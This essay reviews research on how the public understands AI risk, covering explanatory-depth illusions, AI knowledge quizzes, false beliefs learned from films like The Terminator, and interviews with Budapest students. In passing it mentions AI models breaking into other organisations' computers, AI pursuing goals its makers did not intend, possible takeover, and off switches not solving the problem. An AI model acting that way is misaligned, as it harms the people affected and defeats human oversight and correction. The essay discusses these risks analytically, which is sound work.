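The FrameWorks Institute counts the reassurance as a success because it pushes existential fears into the background and leaves room to discuss other problems. That may well help start a conversation about bias. But the reassurance doesn't follow from the definition, since a system can pursue a harmful goal without being aware of anything. The participants seem to have stopped worrying once they gave up a bad reason for it, without having heard this better one.

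The definition also describes the AI of 2022, when the survey experiments began, better than the agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks on their own. Someone who thinks of AI as a program that finds patterns would struggle to explain how AI models broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026.

### Why people don't notice what they can't explain

People often overestimate how well they understand things. Psychologists call one version of this mistake the illusion of explanatory depth. In a piece with that title, Waytz (2017) gives the example of a refrigerator. Most people would say they know how one works, but if asked to explain it step by step, most would fall silent or stammer.

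*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the illusion in 2002. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a full causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain.

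People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, procedures or film plots. Viewers of a film about AI can therefore judge fairly well whether they remember its plot, but they are worse at judging whether they could explain why a machine would act as the one in the film does. They can easily mistake a clear memory of Skynet's attack for an understanding of the danger.

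This may be partly because people answer an easier question than the one they face. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be a question about how to use something or about the mechanism behind it. Someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. People who know how to operate a device may therefore feel that they know how it works.

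People who use AI every day seem more confident that they understand it, but hardly more knowledgeable. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in the summer of 2026, 59 percent of 5,154 American adults said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and got 48 percent right on average. Among daily users, 82 percent said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49 percent. The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't establish that using AI made anybody more confident; confident people may use it more.

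Chatbots could also strengthen the illusion just by being available. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a review, suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. Someone who could ask a chatbot why experts fear an AI takeover may therefore feel no need to ask.

People overestimate their understanding less after they have to explain something. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that the explanation can be about a different subject. People might therefore claim to understand AI less if a pollster first asked them to explain how a zip works, though this would need testing.

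### What the quizzes measure

The most detailed quiz results come from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses the data. Asked what chatbots do, 86 percent correctly chose writing and answering questions in text. Only 39 percent knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of text, and a third thought that programmers had written rules for these systems.

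When asked what a chatbot does when it replies, 28 percent of respondents said it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, with 27 percent choosing that answer. The most common answer, given by 45 percent, was that the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. The question is a little unfair because many chatbots can also search the web, so the "looking up" answer is sometimes partly true. But people who believe that every answer comes from a database will trust invented answers too much, and only 51 percent of respondents knew that AI can make things up.

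*U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* reports even worse results from an older survey. Only 16 percent of 1,547 American adults passed a true-or-false test from the Allen Institute for AI, which required 12 correct answers out of 20. Someone who tossed a coin for every question would pass about 25 percent of the time. Either many people said they didn't know, or they held definite ideas that were wrong. The same two explanations apply to the 48 percent average in the Rutgers survey, which is roughly what guessing would produce.

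None of this is much evidence of whether people understand AI risk. Somebody could know that banks use AI to detect fraud and that chatbots predict words without knowing why researchers worry about wrong goals. Knowing that chatbots predict words might even mislead people into thinking they can't pursue goals. Developers train the same models further to complete tasks, and a wrong goal could come from that training. Believing that AI follows rules written by programmers is a more relevant misconception, because it implies that a dangerous goal would have to be deliberate or a coding error, and that a programmer could simply delete it.

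### Learning false facts from stories

People who lack an explanation may borrow one from fiction. *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) reports three experiments in which people read short stories that mixed true and false information about the real world, then took a general knowledge test. In such a story, a character might mention wanting to cross the Atlantic, "the world's largest ocean", when the largest is actually the Pacific. Readers gave more correct answers where the story had been right and more wrong answers where it had been wrong, and reading a story repeatedly made the effect stronger.

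Participants knew they were drawing on the stories, but reading them also made participants more likely to believe they had already known the information. This was true even of false answers that people who hadn't read the stories rarely gave. If films work the same way, asking viewers whether *The Terminator* influenced them won't tell us much, because they may sincerely believe they always knew that machines become dangerous when they become conscious.

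*Learning errors from fiction* (2006) reports that students relied on stories just as much after researchers warned them to expect errors. They also relied just as much on easier stories, which should have left them more attention for spotting mistakes.

In *Amazing Stories*, Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014) found that readers used less false information from unrealistic stories than from realistic ones. *Ex Machina* is set in a recognisable present and its characters discuss real ideas about AI, so it may mislead viewers more easily than *The Terminator*.

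All of these experiments tested separate facts, most of which readers could look up in an encyclopedia. The belief that consciousness makes machines dangerous is instead a causal idea, which a film conveys through its plot without stating it. Viewers might absorb it more easily because nothing flags it as a claim, or they might discard it along with the rest of the plot. The closest evidence on causal ideas is from *The Day After Tomorrow*, an unrealistic film that may have convinced some Americans that global warming could cause an ice age.

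### Fictional evidence

People can treat a film as evidence even when they know it is fiction, a subtler problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky described in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. More than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, he writes, the first response was a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He points out that people did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in *Terminator 2*, but they still treated the film as though it were a historical case from another planet. When asked to suppose that somebody builds a very smart AI, they replied, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in The Terminator?"

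A historical case is evidence because it actually happened. A screenwriter invented the war in *The Terminator*, and had to choose one sequence of events and fill in every detail, whether or not there was any reason to expect it. A forecaster has to assign probabilities to different possibilities, but an author can't write that the hero is carrying a sword with 30 percent probability and a crowbar with 20 percent.

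Yudkowsky thinks the worst damage occurs before anyone asks whether the film's story is likely. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. For illustration, picking out one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely futures takes 100 bits, and after 98 bits only four futures are left. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find the few futures worth considering, and somebody who begins with "Will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" has skipped that step. This is a problem even for people who answer no, because they have still discussed robot armies and who would win, without considering how many kinds of mind an AI could have or how much depends on the way people build the first ones.

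The essay goes too far in places, such as its suggestion that if glimpsing a single word can shift people's estimates, a two-hour film must badly distort their judgment. In Young and Carpenter's study, reminding people of science fiction had no significant effect overall. Films seem to supply examples more reliably than they change opinions.

Critics who reject AI risk because it sounds like a film make the same mistake as people who believe in it because of one. Researchers also use stories to illustrate their arguments, such as Vinge's prisoner and Bostrom's paperclip factory. These stories aren't evidence either, but readers can examine the premises of the arguments separately. The stories become misleading if people remember them and forget the arguments.

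### Sixty students in Budapest

Interviews with young Hungarians show most clearly how people use films when they talk about AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering. They interviewed 30 before the release of ChatGPT and 30 in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future involving robots and AI, whether or not either was likely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students expected to happen.

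The students easily described bad futures, often mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. About a third used a film as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would know what they meant. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without prompting at some point, although only 15 said they liked it. Some had picked up the plots from jokes and conversations. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

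Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had referred to it. They may have forgotten where their ideas came from, as the readers in the story experiments did, or they may just have found the films useful in conversation.

Few students took the stories literally. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Students typically thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it enormously, and they tended to place anything like the films 100 to 200 years away. Some experts expect it much sooner, and Paul Christiano warned of a possible takeover within three years.

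The students found good futures much harder to describe. They hoped for better health care or less housework, and often imagined something like today's smart homes with more robots. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and blame a shortage of stories about good futures. They argue that people who can't picture a desirable future will find it hard to work towards one, and recommend exercises in which groups agree on such a future and then work backwards to the steps needed to reach it.

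The gap seems real, but films may not be the main cause. One student pointed out that trouble makes a better story than contentment, so people might find bad futures easier to describe for almost any technology. The study didn't include another technology for comparison. The interviewers also asked about robots and AI together, which may have encouraged students to think of films about robots. Students in one city don't represent the public, especially older people who grew up with different films.

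Many of these students could retell a story without believing it, so it would be a mistake to count every mention of Skynet in a survey as a sign of fear. It is less clear what they could explain. In the answers that Vicsek and Pinter quote, people flee from burning cities or sit at home all day as in *WALL-E*, but no student describes how a machine would come to pursue a goal its makers did not intend. The interviewers hadn't asked for that. In the later interviews, students who had used ChatGPT and similar tools relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Experience of AI had mostly given them different risks to worry about, not a better account of the same risk.

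### Do citizens need to know the mechanism?

Most people can't explain how a nuclear reactor works, but democracies still let them vote on nuclear power. It would be odd to demand more of them on AI. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) admits that ordinary people's explanations are coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, but thinks scientists may not be so different. Science works anyway, because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. In *Folkscience*, Keil (2003) argued that people combine a bare outline of how things work with an ability to judge whom to rely on for the rest.

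Disagreements about risk often come from differences in values rather than in technical understanding. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which moral values and attitudes shaped people's views of nuclear waste more than knowledge did. In the paper's own survey, 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts judged possible effects of AI. The experts expected lower risks and greater benefits, and they also gave risks less weight compared with benefits. More facts might change what the public expects, but how much danger to accept for a given benefit is a question of values, on which experts have no special authority.

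Brauner and colleagues mention a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier, so ignorance does not always make people more afraid.

The counterargument is a good one, but it works better for some risks than for others. People can compare nuclear power's decades of accident records with the harm from coal without knowing any physics, but AI takeover has no such record. Relying on experts is also harder when they disagree, and an expert on AI isn't necessarily an expert on its risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The paper is clearly slanted towards AI safety, since it compares scepticism about AI safety with scepticism about climate science. Unfamiliarity may make experts less concerned, but experts who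 already think the risk is silly also have little reason to read about it. In either case, a citizen who wants to defer to "AI experts" would first have to find out which of them have studied the argument.

Understanding how a technology can cause harm matters most when people choose between remedies. Even with nuclear power, a general sense of danger can lead people to the wrong safeguard. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but three melted down because the tsunami had cut off the power for cooling. Someone who knows only that reactors are dangerous might assume that shutting one down makes it safe, and anyone who thinks an off switch solves the problem of AI risk is making a similar assumption.

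Citizens can make a sensible judgement about whether companies should have to let outsiders test powerful AI systems, because such testing makes sense on almost any account of the danger. They are less able to judge whether a ban on conscious machines would protect them, or whether a company's claim that its AI has no feelings should reassure them. Those questions require some idea of what causes the danger, though a very rough one is enough. Someone who knows only that a machine can cause a disaster by doing exactly what its training rewarded knows enough to ask what goal an AI that buys a city's electricity has learned to pursue.
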